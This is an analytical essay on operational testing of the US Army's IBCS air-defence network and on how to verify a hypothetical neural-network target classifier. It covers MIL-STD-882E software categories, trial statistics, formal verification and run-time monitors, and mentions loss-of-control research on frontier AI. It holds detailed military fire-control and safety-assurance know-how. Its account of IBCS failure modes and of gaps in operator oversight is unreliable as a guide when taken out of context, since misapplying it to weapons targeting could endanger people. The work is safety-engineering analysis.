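Leveson recommends repeating the analysis after incidents as well as after planned changes, and the Space Shuttle programme shows why. Its engineers had identified damage from falling foam as a hazard during design, but the programme's standard required hazards to be reassessed only for new or changed designs. The programme had no process for updating the analysis after unexpected events in flight, and foam damage later led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia. The Pentagon's September 2026 limit on repeat safety reviews of counter-drone systems could have a similar effect, because an incident may reveal an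 old risk that the first review missed.

Researchers have also begun to apply STPA to the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) examines the system around a model rather than the model's internal workings. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities and autonomy. The same constraint would make sense in fire control. If a supplier upgrades a classifier from advising the crew to filtering what the crew sees, the crew's old checks may no longer be enough. Applying the constraint requires first measuring what the model can do.

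In an essay covering both nuclear launch and missile defence, Leveson opposes using AI in nuclear command systems because she thinks adequate trust in it cannot be justified. The objection is strongest where a learned component can enable firing by itself, and weaker where simpler equipment can enforce the constraint, such as a launch station that rejects launch orders until an operator has enabled it through a separate channel. Even then, the operator may rely on the classifier to decide whether there is a threat.

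## Operational testing of the Army's Integrated Battle Command System

The Army has spent a decade looking for dangerous combinations in the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) by having soldiers operate it against live aircraft, target missiles and simulated attacks, whereas the Missile Defense Agency's analysts searched for them on paper. In 2016, IBCS had a 6 per cent chance of running for three days without a serious failure. By late 2022 it was far more reliable, but it still made errors identifying aircraft and missiles. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, gave its conclusions about the 2022 test only in a classified report.

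### Losing a radar, a command post or a relay

IBCS replaces each Patriot battery's own control station with Engagement Operations Centers, shelters in which soldiers monitor targets and direct radars and launchers. Interface kits connect Patriot radars, Patriot launchers and the smaller Sentinel surveillance radars to a shared network through either one of these centers or a mobile radio relay. The network carries both threat data and the fire-control solutions that weapons need (DoD Inspector General, 2019), so a launcher that loses its connection loses both.

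If a radar fails, other radars can keep tracking the target as long as they can see it. However, the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2023), a status report on the programme, notes that IBCS could not yet use tracks from outside sensors to engage ballistic missiles with the older PAC-2 interceptor.

If a command post fails, another should be able to take over, since they all run the same software. But any radar or launcher connected only through the failed post loses its connection. The same happens when a relay fails. In 2016 relays failed several times, and operators could not use the radar or launcher on the far side.

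The Army wants the network to remove single points of failure, and some simple arithmetic shows how far it can. Suppose that every radar, command post and relay works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A closed battery with one radar and one control station can then fight 0.95 × 0.95 = 90 per cent of the time. Now take a launcher that can use any of three radars and either of two command posts, but has only one relay. It can fight

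(1 − 0.05³) × (1 − 0.05²) × 0.95 = 94.8 per cent

of the time. Almost all of the remaining risk lies in the relay, and a second one would raise the figure to 99.5 per cent. Extra radars do very little for a launcher that nobody can reach.

### The 2016 user test

From March to May 2016, soldiers operated IBCS at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico and Fort Bliss in Texas. They ran it for three 72-hour periods, took part in two missile flight tests and defended against simulated attacks.

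The system was not ready for the test. It was supposed to average 31 hours between failures serious enough to abort the mission before entering the test, but it had averaged six to eight. DOT&E raised concerns, but the Army went ahead with the test. The finished system was required to have a 90 per cent chance of running for 72 hours without such a failure, and the test showed a 6 per cent chance.

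If failures occur at a constant average rate, the chance of running for 72 hours without one is e^(−72/m), where m is the average number of hours between failures. The required 90 per cent chance corresponds to an m of about 683 hours. A system that just met the 31-hour condition for entering the test would have a chance of only about 10 per cent.

Several of the faults would have mattered in combat:

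- Workstations lagged and froze, and the median repair took 13 minutes. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 195 kilometres in that time.
- For most of the 72-hour runs, screens showed several false tracks when only one target aircraft was flying.
- IBCS could not operate effectively on Link 16. It produced duplicate tracks and had trouble settling which unit should report an object.
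- Soldiers could not coordinate effectively with the people who held the authority to identify targets and approve engagements.

The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, described a firing on 8 April, during the same test period, much more favourably. According to Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Conducts Flight Test of Missile Defense Command System*, the company said the test validated the system's ability to manage several threats at once. This does not contradict DOT&E's findings, because a successful intercept is very weak evidence of reliability. A 6 per cent chance of lasting 72 hours corresponds to a failure about every 26 hours, and a system with that failure rate would complete a two-hour firing without a failure about 92 per cent of the time.

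In August 2016, the production decision planned for that November went on hold until the software was fixed. The Pentagon's inspector general also warned, according to Inside Defense, that the Army could buy IBCS without fully demonstrating that it could manage sensors and weapons, because the Army had not adjusted the schedule after a software delay.

### The retest and the initial operational test

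The Army held a second user test from July to September 2020. In its preliminary analysis, DOT&E found the software more stable and the hardware more reliable, although pandemic travel restrictions kept its staff from observing the test. In some events the command posts displayed inconsistent air pictures, which undermines the main purpose of the network. Faults in the tools that simulated Patriot radars and launchers also made it harder to assess how well IBCS would defend against an attack. The Pentagon approved initial production in January 2021.

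The Army next held the initial operational test, which informs the decision on full-rate production. Software deficiencies delayed the main part of the test from September 2021 to January 2022, according to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air & Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, its yearly article on the programme that includes IBCS. The Army then split the test in two. In the first phase, from January to March 2022, soldiers used software with known faults and found more. The developers changed the software, and the second phase ran from August to October. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2022 article, only data from the second phase would count towards the evaluation of how well the system defends.

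That was reasonable, because results from old software are poor evidence about new software. But two of the three missile flight tests took place in the first phase. In the third, problems with the target and the network prevented any engagement, although the Department of Defense reported that the flight met its test objectives. Two successful flights followed in November, after the operational test had ended. The evidence on how well the newer software defended must therefore have come mostly from simulated attacks and live aircraft.

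DOT&E judges systems in three categories. Effectiveness is whether soldiers can carry out the mission with the system. Suitability covers reliability, repair times, training and ease of use. For IBCS, survivability has mainly meant resistance to cyberattack.

| Test | Effectiveness | Suitability | Survivability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 user test | Immature software prevented a full assessment | Poor reliability, training and manuals | No public verdict |
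| 2020 user test | Simulator faults hampered the assessment | Better reliability than in 2016 | No public verdict |
| 2022 initial test | Classified | Classified | Classified |
| Follow-on test from 2025 | Pending as of March 2026 | Pending as of March 2026 | Pending as of March 2026 |

In its fiscal 2023 article, DOT&E called the 2022 test adequate to support an evaluation in all three categories, meaning that it yielded enough evidence for a verdict, good or bad. The cyber data came from assessments in 2021, before the last software changes. Testers checked some of the fixes in September 2022.

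The Department of Defense's status report, the most informative public account of the 2022 results, gives IBCS's reliability as 88 per cent. If this is the same 72-hour measure as in 2016, IBCS had improved greatly and was just short of the required 90 per cent. The system also defended against air threats from nearly every direction.

One requirement was that IBCS always defend at least as well as the systems already in service. It performed worse than they did against some threats, mainly because it reacted more slowly to fast ones. Against ballistic missiles that separate in flight, it intercepted at lower altitudes than the older system and occasionally targeted the discarded booster. The Department of Defense nevertheless recorded the overall requirement as met "with limitations".

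The listed defects also include erroneous IFF results and faulty classification of anti-radiation missiles. In the 2003 Tornado loss, the IFF reply was missing and the jet was classified as an anti-radiation missile. The Department gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether IBCS would be more or less likely than the old Patriot software to repeat that mistake. The command posts' track pictures still disagreed at times, especially when the network was disrupted or heavily loaded.

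Defense Daily's *Army Completes Final Assessment During IOT&E For Northrop Grumman’s IBCS* quotes Northrop Grumman's claim that the test showed "more informed and faster decisions". Crews may well have decided faster, but the status report attributes some of the long reaction times to tracks that reached IBCS late, a delay that faster decisions would not remove.

The Army announced approval for full-rate production on 10 April 2023 (Pierce, 2023, *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense System Achieves Full Rate Production*). At first, the Army could issue the equipment only to a test battalion in the continental United States, subject to conditions. This seems a sensible compromise, since soldiers could start learning the system while the developers corrected it.

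### The follow-on test of 2025

The follow-on test was meant to check those corrections along with new capabilities. The Army planned it for the summer of 2024 but did not start it until June 2025. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes the final delay to the simulation tools meant to provide realistic threats. The programme could not fully fix them, so testers planned to repeat the simulated attacks in early 2026. The results were to inform decisions on issuing IBCS to ordinary Patriot battalions and sending it to Europe and the Pacific.

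During a live firing on 2 October 2025, soldiers used IBCS to intercept two manoeuvring cruise missiles in a contested environment, according to the Army's account in Sherman (2025), *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test*. "Contested" usually means that the testers used jamming or similar interference.

### What each kind of test can establish

| Method | What is real | Best evidence for | Main weakness |
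|---|---|---|---|
| Missile firing | Radars, links, crew, launcher and missile | The whole chain working from detection to intercept | Very few shots, at targets known in advance |
| Live air operations | Everything except the shots | False tracks, identification and reliability over several days | Few aircraft, and none of them really hostile |
| Hardware in the loop | Command posts, software and crew | Large attacks and repeated failures | Depends on simulated radars and launchers |
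| Pure simulation | Nothing, or only the software | Thousands of variations | Contains only what its programmers put in |

Each test method has caught problems in IBCS that another could have missed. The false tracks of 2016 appeared while real radars followed a real aircraft, and a radar simulator that produced only clean tracks would not have shown them. A simulation could also have missed the network problems that stopped the third firing in 2022. Finding the point at which a battery becomes overloaded requires simulation, because no test range can launch 50 ballistic missiles at it.

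DOT&E considers it infeasible to test every combat scenario live, so it relies on accredited simulations, which have been officially judged good enough for a particular use. Accreditation includes comparing a simulation's predictions with the results of physical tests. The Navy faced the same problem with the onshore laboratories it linked to test battle groups.

Simulation has been the weakest part of the IBCS campaign. DOT&E's fiscal 2024 article reports that a November 2023 test was inadequate to assess effectiveness because the simulation of a new radar was immature and unaccredited. When the Army tested prototypes of that radar in 2024, DOT&E ruled the simulation's accreditation invalid. As a result, DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* does not assess the radar's performance against tactical ballistic missiles, among the main threats it is supposed to track.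 It does conclude that the radar is "not currently suitable" because it was unreliable and took too long to set up and pack away.

An inaccurate simulator can make IBCS look better or worse than it is. If it delivers radar data half a second sooner than the real radar would, IBCS will appear to react faster than it does. If it creates false tracks that the real radar would not, developers may spend months trying to correct a fault that doesn't exist.

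### From ten links to 1,024 states

If a network has ten links and each one either works or fails, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. With five types of target and four crews, there are 20,480 cases. Tests with real equipment and soldiers run in real time, so at an hour per case, testing every case would take more than two years of work day and night. The Army updates the software quarterly, so the software would have changed about nine times by the end.

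Testers can greatly reduce this number. Only 56 of the 1,024 states have two or fewer failed links: one with none, ten with one, and 45 with two. If each link fails 5 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, the network is in one of these 56 states about 99 per cent of the time.

Failures in combat are often not independent. A jammer that blocks five links at once puts the network straight into one of the other 968 states, and this is likely to happen during an attack. The 56 cases are therefore a good test of ordinary breakdowns but not of enemy action. To test for enemy action, testers have to work out which links a jammer or a missile strike would remove together.

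DOT&E also recommends statistical design of experiments, which means choosing test cases so that a few yield as much information as possible. With ten links, six well-chosen states can test every pair of links in all four combinations (both working, both failed, or either one failed alone). But several links are down in most of these states, so if the defence collapses, it may be hard to tell which pair caused it.

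Links can also be slow or lose some messages. Adding one such "degraded" condition for each link raises the number of states from 1,024 to 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Degraded links deserve priority because the inconsistent pictures of 2022 appeared especially when the network was disrupted or overloaded, and because a crew may notice a dead link sooner than a slow one.

New equipment also adds combinations to test. The Army is testing a new version of the Sentinel radar, but DOT&E is concerned that the second phase of its operational test will omit some critical capabilities. The key launcher that the radar is supposed to support will be in its own operational test at the same time. The two tests will not be integrated, so the radar and launcher could both pass without having been tried together.

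### How far AI has entered the system

DOT&E's articles on IBCS from 2016 to 2026 do not name any AI function. Northrop Grumman wants to improve the system's AI aspects, and Lockheed Martin's AI-based recommendation software has exchanged data with IBCS in an exercise. But the public test record covers essentially conventional software, so it does not show how a learned component would behave in the network.

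Target classification would be an obvious place to add a neural network. In 2022, some engagements failed because the system had difficulty classifying targets, especially air-to-surface missiles, and a network trained on real radar recordings might do better than the existing rules. But the Army would probably have to test it against large attacks using the same kind of simulators that have caused trouble since 2020, and the simulations would need to be more realistic than those used to test the existing rules. Simulated echoes may be good enough to test a rule about speed and height, yet lack the small fluctuations that a neural network has learned to use. The classifier could then fail in the simulator and work in the field, or the reverse.

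### The test office after the 2025 cuts

In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E. According to Inside Defense's *The INSIDER daily digest* (2025), the House Appropriations Committee asked for an explanation because, it said, the need for independent testing was widely understood to be increasing, especially for cyber and electromagnetic threats.

In July 2025, DOT&E also stopped overseeing a number of Army programmes, but it kept IBCS under oversight. It gave ordinary reasons for most of the removals, such as cancellation or completed testing. It is less clear why DOT&E dropped a vehicle navigation system designed for use when GPS is jammed, since the Army still planned a follow-on test to support a decision on issuing it to armoured brigades.

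The office's annual report, published in March 2026, strongly emphasizes speed. It calls for "more extreme measures" to reduce or eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Testers would collect usable data from the beginning of development and from early use in the field, when faults are cheaper to fix. This could have helped IBCS, because its workstation failures could have been found without a 72-hour exercise with soldiers.

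The Army has strong reasons to hurry. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that only one of the seven major Army air-defence projects examined by the GAO, the congressional watchdog, had reached soldiers in the field. Delay is also a safety risk, because units without IBCS keep using closed batteries like the one that shot down the Tornado. The Army also plans to send two specially configured examples of the new radar to Guam before its full operational test. That may be justified if Guam would otherwise have no such radar, but the tests beforehand will not cover cybersecurity.

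It is much less clear that independent testing delays programmes. GAO found that programmes on the Pentagon's fast-track route spent development time on immature technology. *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that GAO attributes a delay in the Army's hypersonic missile programme to unclear work standards in production. The main delays in the IBCS tests came from unfinished software, the pandemic and faulty simulators, and cutting the test office would not have fixed any of these problems.

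Combining developmental and operational testing also has a drawback. The new radar took part in four developmental missile flights in fiscal 2025, but DOT&E left them out of its effectiveness assessment because they did not take place in an operational setting. Developers choose conditions that show whether a design works, whereas operational testers want to know how it performs with ordinary soldiers, tired crews and bad network links. Both kinds of data are useful, but whoever judges whether a system is ready has to keep them separate, and preferably that person is not responsible for its schedule.

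Frequent updates strengthen the case for continued testing after approval. For example, the annual report says that the system that distributes cryptographic keys, including those for IFF, could deliver them over a network until an upgrade broke that function. A battery that missed its new keys because of such a fault could stop receiving IFF replies from friendly aircraft.

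## Verifying learned components with safety standards, statistics and run-time monitors

The public tests of IBCS covered conventional software, so the learned component discussed here is hypothetical. In this example, the Army adds a neural network that reads each shared track and labels the object as a missile, a friendly aircraft or something else. Every launcher on the network receives the label. The main error to prevent is labelling a friendly aircraft as a missile, although labelling a missile as friendly could also lead to deaths.

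Engineers would use a safety standard to decide how closely to examine this classifier. They could then test it on many tracks, try to prove that certain errors are impossible, and add a monitor that blocks some of its mistakes in operation.

### Less scrutiny for software that only advises

US military programmes manage hazards under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012). Engineers first rate the severity of a possible accident. An accident that could kill someone or cost $10 million or more, such as the loss of a crewed jet, is catastrophic. For hardware, they combine severity with probability. For software, they combine severity with the degree of control that the program has over dangerous equipment, because the Department considers the probability of a software failure very difficult to determine and does not allow engineers to base it on historical data.

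The table applies this to the classifier, with a catastrophic accident as the possible result. A lower index means more work.

| Control category | How the launchers use the label | Index | Required analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | The label triggers a launch that nothing can stop in time | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 2, semi-autonomous | The label triggers a launch, but an independent safeguard has time to stop it | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
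| 3, redundant fault tolerant | A person must complete the launch, and several independent checks can expose a wrong label | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design |
| 4, influential | The label informs an operator, who need not act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | Requirements and architecture |

All of these also require in-depth safety testing. But if a supplier can argue that the label is only advice, the programme may skip the analysis of design and code, even though the same neural network would need the full analysis if it fired interceptors itself.

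The difference is reasonable because an independent check can catch errors. If the classifier labels one friendly jet in 10,000 as a missile and the operator catches nine in ten of these errors, only one jet in 100,000 remains in danger. If the operator usually defers to the label and catches only one error in ten, nine jets in 100,000 remain in danger, compared with ten if the classifier fired without an operator. Patriot crews deferred to the software in this way in 2003.

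A strict reading of the standard partly solves this problem. Category 3 requires redundant and independent safeguards, and an operator who sees only the label and the track it came from is not independent of either. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) concludes that software providing safety-critical information can be placed no lower than category 3 when a failure could be catastrophic. The programme would then at least have to analyse the classifier's design. However, category 4 covers information of a "safety-related nature", and a programme short of time has an incentive to describe the label that way.

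A programme that relies on operators to catch a classifier's errors could test that assumption by planting wrong labels during exercises and counting how many the operators catch. If they catch few, the classifier effectively makes the decision and should get the same scrutiny as software that fires by itself.

The standard also ranks remedies in order of preference: removing the hazard through design, reducing it through design changes, safety devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. For catastrophic hazards, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. Telling operators to double-check every label is therefore a weak remedy by the Department's ranking.

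The code analysis required at index 1 is also difficult. For conventional software, engineers can check that their tests exercise each condition in a decision and show that the condition affects the outcome. A neural network's code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a few inputs may exercise every line, but the behaviour that matters depends on millions of learned numbers. Nagy and Sivapragasam, who work on Navy systems, think nobody could complete the full index 1 analysis for a learned function.

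They recommend first asking whether conventional software could do the job, and then reducing the learned function's autonomy with a person or conventional safeguards. This is sensible if the safeguards work, but it also means that the easiest way to get an unanalysable classifier through the process is to document an operator as overseeing it, even if that oversight is ineffective.

The standard does not ban software that lacks the required analysis. At index 1, the programme manager must record a high risk and then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment for someone to accept that risk. The classifier could still enter service, but a representative of its users would have to agree.

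### Guidance written for AI

These software categories date from 2012. The Department published a revision, Change 1, in September 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists changes that mostly concern harm to civilians and do not alter the software tables. A speaker at a conference of the NDIA, a defence-industry association, noted the same year that the standard contained no guidance on AI.

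A full revision of the standard has been in preparation for some time. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a working group found 62 gaps in it and that the Air Force might draft a version F, followed by a version G. The Department does not appear to have published either, and in mid-2026 a standards catalogue still listed the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) as the current version.

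Meanwhile, the Army's aviation and missile safety office has been working on its own rules. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel (2024) says current safety requirements probably do not suit AI. The office expected to review systems ranging from simple aids to AI that makes decisions people can override. It planned to adapt several steps for AI, including how engineers rate the software's degree of control and assess its defects.

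Mutuel also identifies points in a learned component's development where safety staff should be involved. One is pruning, in which engineers remove parts of a trained network to make it smaller. Pruning can cause serious errors with little effect on average accuracy. If one test object in 1,000 is a damaged friendly jet and pruning makes the classifier misidentify every such jet, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. To notice the problem, engineers would need to score damaged jets separately.

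The UK MoD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* covers both object-identification software and decision-support tools, such as task allocators. The classifier would therefore fall under this policy whether it fired interceptors or only advised an operator.

The *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026) from SERC, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, calls for "proactive stress-testing" in place of fixed performance scores. Its recommended methods include optimisation-based falsification, in which software searches for inputs that break a safety assumption. To test the classifier, a program could start with a simulated friendly jet and vary its speed, height and descent, keeping each change that raises the score for "missile", until the classifier labels the jet a missile.

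Such a search can find failures that random tests would probably miss. If the classifier fails on one friendly jet in a million, 30,000 random trials have only about a 3 per cent chance of including a failure, while a search guided by the score might find one in a few hundred steps. But the program may also find a combination that no real jet would fly. And because it searches for failures, the number it finds cannot be used to estimate how often the classifier will fail in service.

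### What 30,000 clean trials show

Estimating a failure rate requires trials that represent actual use. If the classifier fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95 per cent upper bound on p, testers look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

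When p is small, the solution is approximately

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could plausibly still be as high as 1 per cent. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. Coalition aircraft took about 22 days to fly that many sorties over Iraq in 2003.

One failure does not invalidate the test, but it raises the required number of trials to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. Even software that is better than required may need these extra trials. A classifier that fails once in 100,000 trials, a tenth of the permitted rate, still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in the first 30,000.

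Poor software can also pass by luck. A classifier with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 has a 5 per cent chance of completing a test of 30,000 tracks without a failure. If a developer produces ten equally bad versions and tests each on new tracks, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes. Testers should therefore report every attempt, including the failed ones.

Testers have to decide what counts as a trial when they measure a classifier's error rate. If the classifier relabels each track once per second, an hour's flight produces 3,600 labels. With an error rate of one in 10,000 labels and independent errors, about 30 per cent of such flights would get at least one wrong label. Since a single wrong label may be enough to start an engagement, an error rate per flight is more useful than one per label.

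Labels from the same flight are also far from independent. A jet with an unusual radar echo will probably look unusual again a second later. If testers collect m labels from each flight, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a flight, a common correction divides the number of labels by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table applies this correction to 30,000 clean labels from 300 flights (m = 100).

| Correlation within a flight | Effective number of trials | Approximate upper bound on the error rate |
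|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,750 | 1 in 920 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

Even a modest correlation makes the evidence about ten times weaker. More recordings of the same flights would help very little, and the testers would do better to record other aircraft, crews and weather.

The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If every jet in the trials has a working transponder, 30,000 clean trials provide no direct evidence about jets without one. Suppose that one wartime flight in 100 has a dead transponder and that the classifier labels half of these jets as missiles. It would then mislabel one flight in 200, which is 50 times the permitted rate.

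Testing a known danger separately can take far fewer trials. After 300 error-free trials on jets with dead transponders, the upper bound on the error rate for those jets is about 1 per cent. If they make up 1 per cent of flights, they add at most about one error per 10,000 flights. The test office could arrange 300 such trials much more easily than 30,000 ordinary ones. The calculation depends on the assumed share of flights with dead transponders, which could be much higher in a fleet with a common fault like the one behind the Gettysburg shootdown.

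### After retraining

Trials run before a classifier is retrained do not bound its error rate afterwards. If each of IBCS's quarterly updates included a retrained classifier, testers would need 120,000 error-free trials a year to show the same limit for every version, too many to run them all as piloted flights.

Recordings make this testing much cheaper. Testers can quickly run a new version on 30,000 recorded flights and apply the 3/n rule, provided the flights still represent current conditions and the developers have not used them. If the developers retrain the new version to fix its errors on those flights, the recordings become training data, and a later error-free result on them is much weaker evidence. An independent test team could keep the recordings secret and tell the developers only the general type of error, although even this reveals some information each time.

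A new version can make fewer errors on average but still mislabel tracks that the old version got right. For example, the old version might mislabel ten jets in a set of recordings and the new one only five, four of which the old version labeled correctly. Crews who have learned which of the old version's labels to distrust have no experience with these four errors, and may trust the label where it has become worse. Testers should therefore examine every track on which the two versions disagree.

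Retraining on data from the field can also preserve old errors. After an engagement, there may be too little wreckage to identify the object. If the developers then use the classifier's own label as the correct answer, they train the new version to repeat any mistakes the old one made.

The Department of Defense requires programme offices to keep looking for hazards after fielding and to consider changes in software, interfaces, users and missions. Safety staff must have a way to find out about such changes. Retraining is one of them. Under rules like the Pentagon's limit on repeat safety reviews of counter-drone systems, the safer policy would be to treat retraining as a material change by default, with less testing if the new version behaves almost identically to the previous one.

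### Checking every input

Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for all of a classifier's inputs, whereas testing can only sample them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) applies formal verification to an aircraft collision-avoidance system that looks up its advice for each situation in tables. The complete tables are too large for current aircraft computers. A neural network can store most of their content in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

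The researchers worked with simplified, open-source versions of the system. They used 40 networks for horizontal manoeuvres and nine for vertical ones, and compared each network's advice with the table at every entry:

- Horizontal: 40 × 53,792 entries, or about 2.2 million. The networks matched 99.65 per cent.
- Vertical: 9 × 4,053,465 entries, or about 36.5 million. The networks matched 97.77 per cent.

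They stored the remaining entries, roughly 7,500 horizontal and 814,000 vertical ones, in a smaller table of exceptions. In operation, the software checks this table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The combined system, which they call a Safety Net, therefore gives the right advice for every entry regardless of the network's quality, though a worse network requires a longer table of exceptions.

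This method also largely solves the problem of retraining, because engineers can run the new network on every entry and build a new list of exceptions, with no sampling error. The networks are supposed to memorise the data, because every possible entry is already known. In most learned software, which has to handle unseen examples, memorising would be a fault.

However, the study does not prove that the advice is right for positions between the values in the tables. The software rounds each measurement to the nearest value. The vertical tables use 65 values for the altitude difference between two aircraft over a range of 16,000 feet, so neighbouring values are 250 feet apart on average. An earlier study by other researchers proved agreement over continuous ranges, but only for a reduced problem with fixed speeds.

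Christensen and colleagues also describe more general proof tools. One, Reluplex, proved ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks, but its computing time grows exponentially with network size. According to a later comparison they cite, no such tool could both settle every case and handle large networks.

Whether any of this could work for the target classifier depends on its inputs. Take a small version that uses only speed, height, descent rate, heading and IFF status. With 100 steps for speed, 100 for height, 50 for descent rate, 36 for heading and three possible IFF states, there are

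100 × 100 × 50 × 36 × 3 = 54 million

combinations. At a million checks per second, a computer would need less than a minute. Engineers could confirm, for example, that the classifier never labels an object as a missile when it has sent a valid encrypted IFF reply. If they found exceptions, they could correct them with a table, as in the Safety Nets study.

A classifier that works on images or raw radar echoes has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Even a ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years, and real sensor images are much larger.

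The other problem is that engineers have no table of correct answers, and a faster computer would not solve it. In collision avoidance, the table defines the right advice, but nobody can write down which patterns of radar echoes come from hostile aircraft, partly because a friendly and a hostile aircraft of the same type can produce the same echo. Engineers can sometimes prove that small changes in the echo do not change the label. This helps against noise and some attempts at deception, but a label that stays the same can still be wrong. Proofs about the small classifier have a similar limit. If a jet's IFF reply never reaches its track, the classifier receives "no reply" as an input, and the rule about valid replies does not protect the jet.

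### A monitor with authority to intervene

Run-time assurance pairs a complex component with a simpler, trusted monitor that checks the component's proposed actions and overrides any that would break a limit. Engineers may then not need to prove that the complex component is always right. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, cite an estimate that traditional verification of autonomous control may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. The time required depends heavily on the target failure rate. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a rate below one failure per billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is already impractical.

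Their study analyses a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies an uncrewed wingman back into formation with a crewed aircraft. The network learns by trial and error in simulation. A monitor keeps the wingman from colliding with the lead aircraft or leaving a permitted area. At each moment, it looks for the command closest to the network's that still satisfies the safety limits:

choose u to minimise ‖u_desired − u‖², subject to every safety limit.

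Here u is the command sent to the aircraft. If the network's command is safe, the monitor passes it on unchanged. If the network outputs a command for a 1 g turn when only turns of at least 1.5 g keep the aircraft inside the permitted area, the monitor changes the command to 1.5 g. A cruder monitor would switch to a preset escape manoeuvre.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the boundary. An aircraft flying straight at it at 200 metres per second, with a sideways acceleration of 2 g, turns in a circle with a radius of

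200² / 19.6 = about 2,040 metres.

If the aircraft starts to turn less than 2 kilometres from the boundary, it will cross. A one-second delay adds another 200 metres to the distance it needs. The monitor must therefore treat some positions inside the permitted area as unsafe, depending on the aircraft's speed and direction. Engineers can calculate these positions from the aircraft's motion without knowing how the neural network produces its outputs.

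In the planned test, a safety pilot on board the wingman could also take over at any time, and a separate monitor would switch off the experimental controls if the aircraft left a restricted range of flight conditions. The flights would take place in daylight and good weather, with almost no other traffic. These precautions suit a first test, but an air-defence network in wartime would have few of them.

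A similar monitor could enforce a geographic limit on launchers. It might reject any launch whose predicted interception point lies inside an airliner corridor, regardless of the classifier's label. Its program could be short and conventional, so engineers could do the code analysis that they cannot do for the neural network. The monitor would still depend on accurate positions, so if tracks can be wrong by 500 metres, the engineers should extend the prohibited zone by at least 500 metres on each side.

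Identity is much harder to check, because a monitor cannot calculate it from an object's motion. To catch every wrong label, the monitor would need a more reliable source of identity than the classifier has, and in that case the launchers should probably use that source directly. A monitor can still look for specific evidence against the label. It could reject a launch if the object has sent a valid IFF reply, flies too slowly for any known missile, or matches a friendly aircraft's planned route and time. Each rule would catch some mistakes, but none would catch a friendly jet that has a dead transponder, is flying fast and has left its planned route.

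This affects the classifier's rating under MIL-STD-882E, because category 3 requires independent safeguards for each hazardous condition. The geographic monitor guards against interceptions in the airliner corridor, but it does not protect a friendly jet outside it. Adding the monitor would therefore not justify a less rigorous analysis of the classifier for the friendly-fire hazard.

The monitor also needs to be tested. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) includes requirements for verifying each safety measure among the steps of safety engineering. Running the monitor without the power to intervene is one way to gather evidence with little risk. Hobbs and colleagues describe an earlier flight test in which the automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, while a safety pilot remained responsible. An air-defence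 unit could run the classifier and its monitor this way in peacetime, then compare their records with the known flights of friendly aircraft.

Such records would show how often the monitor would have protected a friendly aircraft, but they would probably show very little about how often it would have stopped a justified shot. A monitor on an aircraft can usually turn the aircraft away from danger, though this interrupts the mission, whereas in air defence holding fire is safe only if the object is not a missile.

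Suppose a monitor blocks nine in ten launches against friendly aircraft but also one in 50 launches against real missiles. In the earlier example based on Iraq, the crews saw nine missiles and about four friendly jets labelled as missiles. On average, the monitor would fail to block about 0.4 launches against the jets and would wrongly block 0.18 launches against the missiles. With 900 missiles and still about four mislabelled jets, it would protect as many jets but block 18 justified launches. Commanders may reasonably want the monitor to block launches in the first situation and only warn the operator in the second, so someone has to decide when to change the setting.

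## Who answers for an engagement made by a network

Suppose a friendly jet is returning to base at night with a working transponder. A coastal radar tracks it, but the radar's IFF equipment has been dropping replies since the afternoon. A neural network at another unit's command post receives the track without an IFF reply and labels it a missile with 96 per cent confidence. Assignment software picks a third unit's launcher because it has the best shot. An officer at headquarters has 20 seconds to decide and approves the launch. The interceptor kills the jet's two crew members.

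The table shows what each person in this invented case knew and could have done.

| Person | Knew | Could control | Was authorised to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar crew | That IFF replies were going missing | Repairs, and warnings to other units | Report tracks and faults |
| Supplier's engineers | That the neural network had learned only from radars with working IFF | Retraining, and written limits on use | Deliver software for the agreed use |
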